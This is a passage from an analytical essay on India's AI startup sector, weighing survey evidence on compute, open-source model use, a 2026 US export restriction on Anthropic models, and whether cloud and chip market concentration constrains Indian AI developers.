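The research firm Forrester disagrees outright with The Dialogue, arguing in *India's AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test* that India's bottleneck is dependable compute, not talent. Forrester was writing mostly about large enterprises that couldn't take AI systems beyond the pilot stage because they lacked reliable power, cooling and GPUs. A startup running a chatbot on two rented GPUs is in a very different position, so Forrester could be right about those enterprises and The Dialogue about most startups.

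Compute is plainly a main constraint only for the few companies that train models, and helping them means choosing who gets the GPUs. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Business Standard (2026) that the government should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players". Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argued instead for moving money from compute to data, because competition will make computing cheaper without public help. The long-term fall in the cost of computing supports his argument, but startups that need GPUs this quarter can't wait for prices to fall.

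The government is instead taking on more of the risk of idle machines. Under the bidding round for 10,000 new GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time from the winners and pass it on to users as they apply. If it bought every hour at the earlier average bid of about ₹115, this would cost roughly ₹5,040 crore, more than the ₹4,563 crore the mission originally set aside for compute. Users would pay back part of that, but only for the hours they use, so if slow approvals are keeping startups away, the government will be left paying for the unused hours.

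## Testing the finding on reliance on open-source tools

The Dialogue found that 96.2% of AI developers (probably 102 of 106) rely on open-source tools, and the Competition Commission of India found that 76% of startups build with open-source technologies. A survey Activate published in February 2026 seems to contradict both findings.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue | AI developers who rely on open-source tools | 96.2% |
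| CCI study | Startups that build with open-source technologies | 76% |
| Activate survey | Deployments that use proprietary Western models through an API, a paid connection over the internet | 74% |
| Activate survey | Deployments that use a model the company customised or trained itself | 13% |
| Activate survey | Deployments that use open-source models | 13% |

Open Source For You quoted Activate's verdict: "The 'open source India' narrative doesn't match what's actually running in production."

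### One product in all three surveys

All three surveys can be right, because an AI product has many parts and the model is only one of them. The chatbot that answers questions in Tamil about a bank's loans might look like this:

| Part | What it does | What the startup uses | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming libraries | Connect the parts and handle routine tasks | Python and free add-ons | Open source |
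| Database | Stores loan rates and past conversations | PostgreSQL | Open source |
| Model | Writes the answers | An OpenAI model, through an API | Proprietary |
| Hosting | Keeps the chatbot online | Amazon's servers, running Linux | A proprietary service on an open-source operating system |

The founder could truthfully tell The Dialogue that the startup relies heavily on open-source tools, and tell the commission that it builds with open-source technologies. Activate would count the same chatbot among the 74% that use proprietary Western models. If the founder replaced the OpenAI model with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that lets anyone download its models, only the answer to Activate would change.

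The startup pays nothing for Python or PostgreSQL, so most of what it spends on these four parts goes to OpenAI and Amazon. It could take nine-tenths of its code from open-source projects and still depend on two American companies for the parts it pays for.

Programmers everywhere build on open-source software, so a figure close to 100% isn't surprising. The four developers who apparently don't rely on it may have thought the question was about AI models.

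The press accounts are consistent with that reading. Free Press Journal used the IANS wording, open-source "tools", while the PTI story in Rediff reported that 96.2% relied on open-source "AI". Descriptions of the commission's 76% figure vary in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that 76% of startups build on open-source "technologies", while the Linux Foundation wrote that they used "open source AI".

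The broader word fits the commission's data better. Its survey found that 66% of startups used generative AI models. If 41 startups answered both questions, then 31 built with open-source technologies and 27 used generative models, so at least four of the 31 must have meant other software.

The surveys also counted different things. Suppose ten developers each run two products. All ten use open-source tools, and three use an open model in one product each. Then 100% of developers rely on open-source tools and 30% use an open model, but only 15% of the products (3 of 20) use one.

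The share of Activate's deployments that used open models could be anywhere from 13% to 26%, because the 13% that used customised or self-trained models may include open models that a startup had trained further. The share is probably near the bottom of that range. Activate also reported that 48% of builders used OpenAI in production, 25% Anthropic and 15% Google, which leaves 12% for all other suppliers if each builder named only one. Many of the customised models were also probably versions of closed ones, which some owners let customers adapt for a fee.

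### Why larger companies use more open models

In Activate's later survey of technology leaders at 77 established companies, 48% used Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The share was 66% at companies with more than 2,000 employees. Only 3% of the builders surveyed in February used Chinese open-weight models.

This doesn't mean that use rose sixteenfold in a few months, because the second survey covered different companies and let their leaders name several suppliers. The companies used three on average. A company that ran its customer service on OpenAI and one internal tool on Alibaba's Qwen would count towards the 48%, even if it used Qwen for only 2% of its AI work. Activate itself attributed the high figure for large companies partly to the number of teams experimenting.

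Large companies also have more reason to run models themselves. Two rented H100 GPUs cost about ₹255,000 a month at the price used earlier. Sarvam AI charges ₹25 per million output tokens for its own open model, according to Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. The same money would therefore buy a startup about 10.2 billion tokens. Ignoring the smaller charge for reading the questions, that covers 34 million chatbot answers of 300 tokens each, more than almost any young startup's chatbot gives in a month.

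A small startup that runs its own open model would therefore usually pay more and need operations staff, who are already hard to find. Larger companies can spread both costs over many more users. In Activate's second survey, 52% of the companies combined paid APIs with other arrangements, such as running models themselves. Activate called relying on APIs alone "a stage of development".

So the 13% figure from February probably understates how much Indian industry as a whole uses open models. It is still the better guide to the young companies that make up much of India's AI startup scene, and The Dialogue's claim about lower barriers was about those companies.

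### What it means to call a model a substitute

The Dialogue's more relevant finding is that over 79% of AI developers (which would be 84 of 106) see open-source models as at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones.

In competition analysis, two products are substitutes if enough customers would switch to one when the other got worse or more expensive. Authorities often test this by asking whether the seller would profit from a lasting price rise of 5–10%.

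Suppose a company sells access to a closed model to 100 startups at ₹100 each, and serving each one costs ₹40. Its profit is ₹6,000. If it raises the price to ₹110, it makes ₹70 from every startup that stays. Its profit would rise slightly to ₹6,020 if 14 startups left, but would fall to ₹5,950 if just 15 did.

This helps The Dialogue's case, because an open model can hold down a closed model's price even if most customers would never switch. But the calculation depends on how many would switch, and "at least a partial substitute" doesn't provide that number. Either five or 80 of the 84 developers could see open models as full substitutes.

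"Partial" could also mean several things. One developer may find that an open model can summarise documents but can't hold a conversation in Tamil, so they could move the summaries to it but would have to pay the higher price for the conversations. Another may find that an open model does everything slightly worse, and would switch if the price doubled but not if it rose by 10%. A third might be happy with the open model's answers but need two months to rewrite the product around it.

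The question was also about developers' opinions, which can differ from what they do. In Open Source For You's account of the Activate survey, only 4% of builders chose open weights and 2% chose Llama, Meta's open model family. Those low figures don't prove that open models are poor substitutes, because people can prefer one product at today's prices and still switch if its price goes up. But a developer who has never run an open model in a real product is guessing how well it would work.

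A more useful question would have been how much of their usage developers would move, and where, if their supplier raised its price by 10% for a year. Many might say they would switch from OpenAI to Google, which would restrain OpenAI's prices even without open models. Open models matter most if all the closed suppliers become more expensive at the same time.

### How far behind open models are, and what they cost

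In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba, and are some months behind the best proprietary ones.

A delay of a few months matters little for the loan chatbot. Its answers depend mostly on the bank's current rates, which the startup supplies, and a model doesn't need to be the world's best to repeat them correctly in Tamil.

The gap matters more for agents. If the open model gets each step right 98% of the time and the closed one 99%, the open model would finish the 20-step task described earlier 67% of the time and the closed one 82%. A startup might pay several times as much per token to avoid those failures. The established companies in Activate's second survey named accuracy, ahead of cost, as the main obstacle to using AI more widely. For them, a cheap open model is a poor substitute if it makes more mistakes.

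Open models are stronger in simple, high-volume work. Kanchwala reported that in Sarvam's results, its 105-billion-parameter open model matched Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at a much lower price. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models, so the comparison shows that a startup can replace an inexpensive closed model with an even cheaper open one, but it doesn't help a startup that needs the most capable model.

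The price per token can also be misleading. An open model that needs two attempts at a task, or writes twice as many tokens to reach the same answer, loses half its price advantage or more. A startup should compare the cost of each finished task, including the time its staff spend correcting mistakes.

### The American order of June 2026

According to Singh, The Dialogue thought open tools make startups less dependent on single providers. That is plainly true of libraries and databases, but for models it depends on whether the startup uses an open one. In June 2026, the American government showed why that choice could matter.

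Anthropic, a leading American AI company, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as its most powerful public model. The next day, someone published a way around its safety controls. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Claude Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as "by several accounts" the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

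CNA reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) that the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't easily check the nationality of everyone on a shared service, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. It called the order disproportionate.

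The US Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The models had been unavailable for about two and a half weeks.

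The direct harm to Indian startups was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it became unavailable, so few products can have depended on it. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so a startup that had switched to Fable 5 could have gone back to the model it used before.

An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have been much worse. A quarter of the builders in Activate's February survey, about 61 of 244, used Anthropic's models in production. Nearly all of an Indian startup's staff and customers are foreign nationals under American law, so a nationality rule would cut the startup off completely even if Anthropic could enforce it selectively.

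Using several suppliers helps only partly. In Activate's second survey, 44% of the companies used OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, which protects them if one of the three has an outage or raises its prices. But all three are American, so a single US government order could apply to them all.

It is hard to judge how likely that is. A single restriction on two models, which the American government withdrew within three weeks, is weak evidence of a lasting policy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), nevertheless called it an escalation in the use of export controls and suggested that companies consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. The government has reason not to impose such restrictions often, because foreign customers who expect to lose access will look for other suppliers.

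### Sarvam's service for running open models

Sarvam launched one such alternative on 16 November. Its Token Factory lets startups use several models, run on computers in India, through a single connection. A startup sends a question to the model it chooses, and Sarvam runs that model on Sarvam's own infrastructure, so the startup doesn't have to rent a GPU. In July, Sarvam had already announced plans for an inference platform in India, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

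Sarvam offered eight models, of which six were Chinese and one was its own, as Bordoloi noted in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026). The Chinese models included at least one from each of the four labs named above. Many Indians objected online, because Sarvam is one of the main advocates of AI independence for India. A Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), called the company the "poster child" for AI that suits India's languages and cultures.

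Bordoloi defended Sarvam as a business that needs income from running other people's models while it develops its own. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI already sell the same kind of service. But he agreed with critics that public money might be subsidising GPUs that mostly run Chinese models, and that Chinese models raise concerns about data security.

The point about money holds only if Sarvam runs Token Factory on government-subsidised GPUs. Even then, many of the government's GPUs were idle in the autumn, so using them to run a Chinese model for a paying Indian startup may be better than leaving them unused.

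The worry about data depends on where the model runs. If a startup uses a Chinese lab's own service in China, the lab receives the customers' questions. An open-weight model is a file of numbers, and when Sarvam runs that file in India, the questions don't go to the lab that made it. Chinese training could still affect how the model answers questions about the border with India, for example, and code that it writes could contain security flaws. Sarvam or its customers can test for such problems but may not find them all.

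| How a startup gets its model | Who receives its customers' questions | Who could cut it off | What it could do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model, through the owner's API | The owner | The owner or the American government | Move to a different model and test the product again |
| Chinese open-weight model, through Token Factory | Sarvam | Sarvam or the Indian government | Find another company that runs the same model |
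| Chinese open-weight model, on rented GPUs | The startup, on the cloud provider's machines | The cloud provider or a government with power over it | Copy the file to another provider |

The biggest advantage of open weights, shown in the last column, is that a startup can keep the same model and change only who runs it. A startup that loses a closed model has to switch to one that behaves differently and recheck all its instructions and safeguards.

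The Indian government is in the table because it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. A similar ban on Chinese models would be harder to enforce against companies that had already downloaded them, but banks and ministries would obey it, so a startup that sells to them shouldn't assume Chinese models will always be acceptable.

Downloading a model also guarantees access only to that version. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing new models, or kept their best ones closed, Indian companies would still have the old files but would fall steadily behind.

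### Relying on open models or building Indian ones

BMZ Digital.Global's *Advancing Open-Source AI in India* (2026), a policy brief from a German development programme and its Indian partners, lists transparency, reproducibility, customisation and affordability as direct benefits of open models, and competition, accountability and digital sovereignty as longer-term ones. The Carnegie Endowment found that for about three decades the Indian government has preferred open-source software for public purchases and its own operations.

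Customisation may matter most to startups. Kapoor and Saad described many Indian startups as "thin AI wrappers" that rent a foreign model and put an application around it. Such a startup is in trouble if the model's owner adds the same feature or changes the price. They cited the commission's finding that only 23% of businesses had invested in their own training data or fine-tuned models.

A startup can get out of that position by training an open model further on its own data, as IMA India's *India at the AI Fork in the Road* (2026) recommended. The startup keeps the resulting model, so a supplier can't withdraw it and a competitor can't rent it. A wrapper with good customers and unusual data would gain a lot from this, but one with neither would only add to its costs.

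The argument for building Indian models starts from the weaknesses of open models, one of which is how they handle Indian languages. A model trained mainly on English can split a Tamil sentence into many more tokens than an English sentence with the same meaning, so a startup pays more to serve its Tamil customers. Further training improves the model's Tamil but usually doesn't change how it splits text. A lab that trains a model from scratch can choose a method that suits Indian scripts.

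Culture also matters. A researcher told Shaastra, a magazine from the engineering university IIT Madras, that Indian AI should reflect the country's own philosophical traditions and social realities, and not be a translation of somebody else's. This is hard to measure, but it has practical consequences. For example, a health chatbot that speaks fluent Tamil is still a bad product if it recommends foods nobody in the district eats.

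Building its own models would also keep that skill in India. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam argued that India needs to be able to make the models it requires, as ANI reported in *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). Engineers who have trained one model could train the next if foreign labs stopped sharing theirs. Kumar has an interest in this argument because his company sells Indian models, but his point about skills doesn't depend on that interest.

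Sarvam has tried both adapting open models and building its own. IMA India used it as an example of the first approach, while Dhruvaraj (2026) wrote in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that the company trains its models from scratch in India. In July, Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, at a fifth of the price of global rivals.

A low price won't persuade companies to adopt a model that isn't good. Activate Signal's *India AI Year in Review 2025* argued that companies would be slow to adopt a Sarvam model that did well in Indian languages but fell short of the leading American models in English, regardless of who owned it. This is a serious objection because many Indian businesses work in both languages, often in the same conversation. Bordoloi went further and advised India not to compete in general-purpose models, because the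 field is too expensive and moves too fast for a newcomer to catch up. He suggested following the example of India's IT industry, which grew by providing services on top of technology developed elsewhere.

Bordoloi's advice looks right for most startups. They build applications, and a good open model hosted cheaply in India would give them most of the protection they need. The case for public spending on Indian models is stronger where foreign labs have little reason to do the work, such as speech in smaller languages. It is also stronger where the government couldn't accept a foreign model, as in defence, and neither case requires India to match the best American model.

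A startup can also address its own dependence at little cost. It could collect a few hundred real customer questions, with answers approved by its staff, and test an open model on them every month. If the model does well enough, the startup has a replacement ready in case its supplier raises prices or goes offline. If it doesn't, the startup learns which tasks would fail, which the phrase "at least a partial substitute" doesn't specify.

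## Does the evidence rule out market concentration as a constraint?

The survey does not rule out market concentration as a constraint. It is reasonable evidence that most of the AI developers The Dialogue reached have enough suppliers to choose from, but the published conclusion is much broader. According to Rediff's report, talent and data hold the industry back "rather than market concentration or exclusionary conduct by big tech firms". This conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

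| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a survey of developers can add |
|---|---|---|
| The market is not concentrated | Each supplier's share of sales in a defined market, over several years | Little, unless it asks how much they spend with each supplier |
| Large firms are not excluding rivals | Contracts, prices, costs and the experience of those rivals | Leads for an investigator |
| Developers do not feel held back by either | Answers to a question that offers both as options | Most of the evidence |

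Any of these can be true while the others are false. If all 106 developers could name six cloud companies, they could truthfully report plenty of choice, even if 100 of them bought from the same one.

Exclusion is harder for customers to see. According to Mondaq's *Let Innovation Breathe but Keep the Doors Open*, a legal commentary, tying products together becomes exclusionary when a company keeps customers through restrictive choices rather than a better product. The commentary advises competition authorities to examine conduct, intent and effects. A developer sees only its own contract and bill, which are rarely enough to judge any of these.

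Customers may like conduct that hurts a rival. Suppose a large cloud company gives a startup ₹2 million of free credits. The startup is pleased, but a small Indian cloud company that can't match the offer loses a customer. If that happens often enough, the small company closes, and startups may pay more a few years later. Whether the credits are unfair depends on the large company's costs and market position, which the startup doesn't know. In The Dialogue's survey, 85% of the developers use public cloud, so most are customers of the cloud companies and few are likely to be rivals.

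The survey could support the remaining claim, about how developers feel, but the press accounts omit the key figure, the share of developers who named concentration or big firms' conduct as a barrier.

### How concentrated the markets are

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The index is 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly and 100 for a market of a hundred firms with 1% each.

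Because the score squares each firm's share, it depends on how the leading firms divide their combined share as well as on its size. If three cloud firms hold 65% of a market in equal parts, each has 21.67%, and together they contribute about 1,408 points. If one has 40% and the others have 12.5% each, they contribute 1,600 + 156.25 + 156.25, or about 1,913. Under the merger guidelines that American authorities issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points, so a market where three firms hold 65% could fall on either side of the threshold. In the 2010 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500.

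The 65% figure for India is correct, but the Competition Commission of India took it from Market Research Future, the firm with the very high forecast for India's AI market. In 2024 Amazon had 32.6% of the Indian cloud services market, Microsoft 20.8% and Google 11.5%, for a total of 64.9%. Together, these three shares add 1,628 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The other 35.1% would add almost nothing if hundreds of small firms shared it, and about 400 points if three firms nearly as large as Google did.

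Nayyar also wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 46% of the data layer. This figure comes from Market Research Future too, and the sum is right (19.2% + 11.3% + 15.3% = 45.8%). But the largest supplier in that layer, with 23.4%, is Appen, a company that pays people to produce and label training data. The category covers datasets that companies sell or host, so it doesn't include the information Google and Amazon collect from their own users, which is what critics worry about most.

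The cloud market looks far more concentrated in *AI Markets and Competition in India*, a study by Malik, Jain and colleagues published by ICRIER, an economic research institute in Delhi. According to its figures, which come from the data firm IDC, the top three cloud companies had 87% of India's cloud infrastructure market in 2023, compared with about 69% worldwide. Even if the three shared that 87% equally, the concentration score would be at least 2,523.

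| Market | Leading shares | HHI | Equal-sized firms that would give that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, India, 2024 | Amazon 32.6%, Microsoft 20.8%, Google 11.5% | 1,628 to 2,025 | 5 or 6 |
| Cloud infrastructure, India, 2023 | Top three firms 87% | At least 2,523 | Fewer than 4 |
| AI training data, India | Appen 23.4%, Amazon 19.2%, Google 15.3%, Microsoft 11.3%, Scale AI 9.4% | 1,366 to 1,550 | 6 or 7 |
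| GPUs, worldwide, early 2024 | Nvidia 88% | At least 7,744 | Little more than 1 |

The two cloud figures probably measure different markets, so they don't show that the leaders' share fell from 87% to 65% in a year. The 87% figure covers infrastructure, which means rented servers, storage and networks. Market Research Future probably counted much more, which would make the leaders' share smaller, because its list of smaller vendors includes PixelCrayons, a software development company.

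Neither figure covers GPU rental, the market that matters most to a startup training a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete there with Indian companies such as E2E Networks and Yotta, and with the government's subsidised machines, so the three companies' share could well be lower. A startup that pays for a model by the token is buying in a different market. Activate's February figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give that market a score of at least 3,154 if each builder named one supplier and all builders spent the same amount. Those are big assumptions, but the score suggests that the market for models may be more concentrated than the market for cloud services.

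Nayyar gives 88% as Nvidia's share in India, but the commission labels that figure a global share. The mistake doesn't change much, since Nvidia made at least 77% of the GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's first bidding round. That share alone contributes at least 5,929 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration.

The claim that the market isn't concentrated is wrong for chips and doubtful for cloud. It is probably right for applications, where hundreds of Indian companies compete. A high score on the concentration index doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a firm can win a large share by being better. Authorities mostly use the index to decide which mergers to examine more closely.

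Malik and colleagues also give figures that show why counting suppliers is a poor substitute for measuring market shares. OpenAI had built about 5.5% of the 398 large AI models that Stanford University researchers tracked, but it had about 34% of the American business market in 2024. Developers had hundreds of models to choose from that year, but over half of business use went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

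### The case for The Dialogue's view

A large market share gives a firm little power if its customers can easily go elsewhere. It therefore matters that 74.5% of developers see enough choice of compute providers, the result Free Press Journal put in its headline. The Rhodium Group also describes idle machines, so if Amazon raised its prices in India, suppliers with spare GPUs could take on its customers immediately.

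The companies that run AI platforms made a similar argument to the Competition Commission of India. They said their cloud contracts were non-exclusive, and described a customer that had made another company its main cloud provider. This example of one unnamed customer shows that switching is possible, but not that it is cheap. Spare capacity restrains a large supplier only if customers can afford to move to it.

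New companies have also kept entering the industry. Malik and colleagues counted 12 generative AI startups founded in India in 2019, 53 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. If the big cloud companies were keeping newcomers out, the number founded each year should have stayed low.

But most of these startups build applications, so they are customers of the cloud companies, not competitors in renting out servers. Their growth is a better test. Only one, Krutrim, had reached a valuation of a billion dollars by 2024, compared with 43 worldwide. India had about 10% of the world's generative AI companies, which would suggest four or five at that valuation, but only about 4% of the funding, which would suggest fewer than two. A lack of investment therefore explains most of the gap without any need to blame big technology firms. Investment in these startups fell from $830 million in 2022 to $286 million in 2023.

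The Dialogue's most direct support seems to come from the commission's own survey. Of the 41 startups that answered, only three (7%) named entrenched dominance as a concern and only two (5%) named exclusionary practices.

The commission asked which competition problems might arise as businesses adopt AI, not whether market concentration limits AI growth. The most common answer (37%) was collusion, such as pricing software that learns to keep prices high. A startup could worry most about collusion and still find its cloud supplier too powerful.

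The categories overlap as well. Another 22% named predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out rivals), which the commission's own text classes as exclusionary conduct. Across both answers, 9 to 11 of the 41 startups (22–27%) were concerned about some form of exclusion. That is still a minority, which favours The Dialogue, but much less strongly than 5% would. It would also help to know who the two companies were. The survey included only a handful of compute providers, and if two of those complained of exclusion, that would be far more serious than if two chatbot makers did.

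The finding that 62% of consumers consider switching easy is weak evidence against market concentration as a constraint. A person can leave a chatbot in a minute, but the startup that runs it may need months to leave its cloud provider. Easy switching by consumers can even make the startup's position worse, because if its provider raises prices, it can't pass on the increase without losing customers.

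Some of the commission's other answers concern concentration in industries that use AI, such as retail and logistics, rather than among AI suppliers, so they support The Dialogue less than they appear to. Of the businesses that use AI, 48% thought it moderately reduces market concentration, 7% thought it does so significantly, and 28% were unsure. A small shop that forecasts demand with AI may compete better against a chain, but both could be renting the software from the same supplier.

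Some lawyers agree with The Dialogue for a different reason. In Legal 500's *Antitrust and competition*, a guide to Indian law, they say competition problems in AI compute are unlikely because there is so much innovation in chips and other infrastructure. They also doubt that any partnership could harm competition in an Indian AI market, citing a deal that gave customers of the telecom company Airtel a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service.

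Their prediction could turn out right, but innovation hadn't reduced Nvidia's lead by early 2024. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all designed their own AI chips by then, yet Nvidia's share had risen from 84% to 88% in a year. All three are also large cloud companies, so if their chips succeed, Nvidia will lose power, some of which may pass to them.

### The case against it

The Competition Commission of India sounds much more worried in its text than its survey results suggest. It argues that the big technology firms supply most of the infrastructure, so startups have few suppliers and little bargaining power. Under some contracts, startups' data flows back to those firms and adds to their advantage. A startup that builds on another company's model may have to rewrite its product when the model changes. The commission describes startups as apprehensive about "overwhelming market concentration".

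The survey's interviews provide some support for the view that market concentration is a constraint. Startups said that their credit agreements with suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft usually follow standard terms, while they negotiate with their own customers. A startup on standard terms has to accept its supplier's price, even though its own prices are open to bargaining. The suppliers also rank their partners as "gold" or "platinum" by how much business they bring.

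Still, standard terms are common in competitive markets too. Hardly anyone negotiates a phone contract, even where several networks compete. The commission also writes mostly about what "may" or "could" happen, and it doesn't report how many startups have lost money or customers because of a supplier's conduct.

The commission's text says startups have limited choice, but in its survey only 15% of them (six companies) named reduced choice as a concern, and 29% called access to cloud services a barrier. Those answers are closer to The Dialogue's findings than to the commission's warnings. The commission's best evidence for concentration is the market shares, which come from a market research firm.

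Malik and colleagues are more concerned with how cloud companies connect the layers of the industry. A company that rents out servers can also design chips, sell its own models, host other people's models and invest in applications. Malik and colleagues list free credits, discounts for committed spending, bundling and limits on moving between systems among the reasons early leaders in cloud computing stay ahead.

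They also document many partnerships in India:

- Microsoft agreed in February 2024 to provide Sarvam AI with computing and offer its voice models through Microsoft's cloud.
- Google helped the Indian company CoRover develop its BharatGPT model.
- Amazon and OpenAI invested in Portkey, whose software connects developers to several companies' models.
- Nvidia agreed to supply more than 16,000 GPUs to Yotta in a deal worth $500 million, and has similar partnerships with Reliance and Tata.

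Portkey's product makes it easier to switch models, which a dominant supplier would want to prevent. An investor could use its influence to weaken the product, or could just expect to make money from it. The Nvidia deals matter because several of the Indian alternatives to Amazon and Microsoft depend on Nvidia.

The partnerships don't prove that the Indian companies are locked into them. Sarvam now runs other companies' models on its own infrastructure through Token Factory, so its deal with Microsoft didn't stop it from selling a competing service. Most of the direct investments were also tiny. Google put $204,000 into one Indian startup and gave another a $100,000 prize, while Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 alone. Malik and colleagues found three notable acquisitions of Indian generative AI companies, by Jio, Adobe and Typeface, none of which is a leading cloud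 company.

Prosus, a large European internet company with investments in Indian startups, funded the ICRIER study through a grant. Such startups buy a lot of cloud services, so Prosus would gain from rules that made cloud cheaper. The study is less one-sided than its sponsor's interests might suggest, and cites the rise of Anthropic and Perplexity as a sign that established firms don't always win. Its data end in September 2024, before the government's subsidised GPUs arrived.

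Nayyar objects to the commission's voluntary measures on the grounds that the usual test, whether consumers pay more, comes too late in digital markets. A firm can sell at a loss until it has enough users to lock in. It can then expand cheaply into neighbouring markets, for instance by bundling a new service with one its customers already need. It can also buy a future competitor while that company is too small for the deal to look harmful.

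Nvidia is his main example. It combines its chips with CUDA, its software for programming them. As more developers write for CUDA, more tools become available for it, and switching to another company's chips gets harder. A lead can therefore last even if a rival makes an equally good chip.

Nayyar gives a persuasive account of how market power could grow but says little about how much harm it has done in India so far. He mentions bundling, deep discounts on models and limits on switching between cloud providers, but doesn't estimate how many Indian startups they affect. The Dialogue could have helped by asking developers in its survey whether a supplier had ever offered them a discount on the condition that they not use a competitor.

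### Whether concentration could cause the shortages

Critics can also accept The Dialogue's ranking but reject its interpretation. When large companies outbid startups for engineers, their market power can look like a talent shortage. Their control of computing power and data could have a similar effect, leading developers to complain about expensive compute and scarce data rather than concentration.

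The cloud bill from earlier shows how this could happen. Moving to an Indian provider would save that startup about ₹318,000 a month, enough to pay for another engineer. If the startup can't afford to move, its founder might say in a survey that talent is the problem, when it is short of staff because its cloud bill is high.

High prices don't prove market power, though, because compute would be expensive even with ten equal cloud companies. All ten would need chips, electricity and buildings, and they would probably buy the chips from Nvidia. To blame concentration, an investigator would have to show that prices are well above what efficient suppliers need to charge. The gap between foreign and Indian prices for the same GPU may be a sign of market power, but foreign clouds also offer more tools, and the Indian price depends partly on a government scheme.

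Market concentration can explain why startups lack private data, but not the problems with public data. Large platforms have years of searches, purchases and messages that a startup can't obtain. In the Competition Commission of India's survey, 52% of the businesses using AI thought that companies with more data had a significant advantage, and another 38% saw some advantage. But concentration doesn't explain why two government departments use different district codes, or why there is a lack of recordings in Lepcha. The 63.2% figure in The Dialogue's survey concerned standardisation, which is mostly a problem with public data.

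Talent is an intermediate case. When employers bid up engineers' pay, the job market is competitive and the engineers benefit. But startups lose out if the winning bidders are spending profits from market power elsewhere. That could be true of the largest technology firms, but startups also compete for staff with banks, Indian IT companies and each other. Large employers report shortages too. If India had ten times as many people who could run AI systems, hiring would be easier for everyone, however concentrated the cloud market was.

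If the market had many equal suppliers, mismatched government files and most of the shortage of experienced operations staff would remain, but lock-in and part of the cloud bill might go away. Concentration therefore probably makes some of the shortages worse without being their main cause. This is a larger role than The Dialogue allows, though smaller than its critics suggest.

### Acting after harm or setting rules in advance

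This matters for policy because India must choose between two ways of regulating large digital firms. Suppose a big cloud company started charging startups more if they used a competitor's AI model.

Under the Competition Act of 2002, being dominant isn't illegal, so the commission would have to define the market, show that the company was dominant in it and show that it had abused its position. With 32.6% of cloud services, Amazon might not count as dominant. The commission also couldn't add up the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because it has ruled that the Act doesn't cover joint dominance by competing firms. The Act's separate rules on agreements might still apply to the contract.

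Under the draft Digital Competition Bill, firms above certain thresholds would become "systemically significant digital enterprises", and regulations would set out what they must and must not do in each service. If the regulations banned the surcharge, the commission would only have to show that the company had imposed it. The draft's list of services doesn't include AI models, but Malik and colleagues say the list is in a schedule to the bill so that the government can add services later.

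The main argument for setting rules in advance is speed, because a startup with enough money for 18 months can't wait years for a decision. But Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing the Need for a New Draft Digital Competition Bill* (2025) shows that much of the delay comes after the commission has decided. One case against Google had been before the appeals tribunal for six years, with 24 scheduled hearings by July 2024. Two other cases had been on appeal for two years each. The draft bill keeps the same appeal route, first to the tribunal and then to the Supreme Court, so it could shorten investigations and still leave startups waiting for the courts.

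Rules set in advance can also ban practices that help startups. A ban on free cloud credits would protect small cloud companies but remove support that many founders rely on in their first year. The commission can weigh these effects when it examines one company's conduct, but a general rule applies the same decision to every company.

The parties mostly take predictable positions. The Dialogue prefers voluntary measures to fixed rules. Google's *Powering India's AI ambition* welcomed the Competition Commission of India's study and attributed the country's progress in technology to growing access to key inputs. The AI platform companies told the commission that existing law was well equipped to address competition concerns, but conceded that some deals could harm competition, such as exclusive contracts to supply cloud services and exclusive rights to an AI developer's technology.

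Some startups complained to the commission about big firms' discriminatory practices and control of data, while others warned against too much regulation. Many of their requests had little to do with the bill. For example, they wanted the government to publish anonymised data and create a body to set standards for testing AI products.

The critics want stronger rules. Business Standard's *Safeguarding Competition in India's AI Market* (2025), an editorial published soon after the commission's study, said India must define which firms are gatekeepers. According to Nayyar, a parliamentary committee on finance said the stalled bill had left a "critical regulatory gap".

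The government does not appear to be in a hurry. No bill had reached Parliament by April 2026, though a new draft may have appeared since.

The commission has so far relied on persuasion. CUTS's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, which compares the Indian study with a Japanese one, describes India's approach as light-touch and self-regulatory. The commission promised a conference on AI regulation, agreements to work with other regulators, and a think tank of economists, lawyers and technologists. It also recommended self-audits and published a checklist for them.

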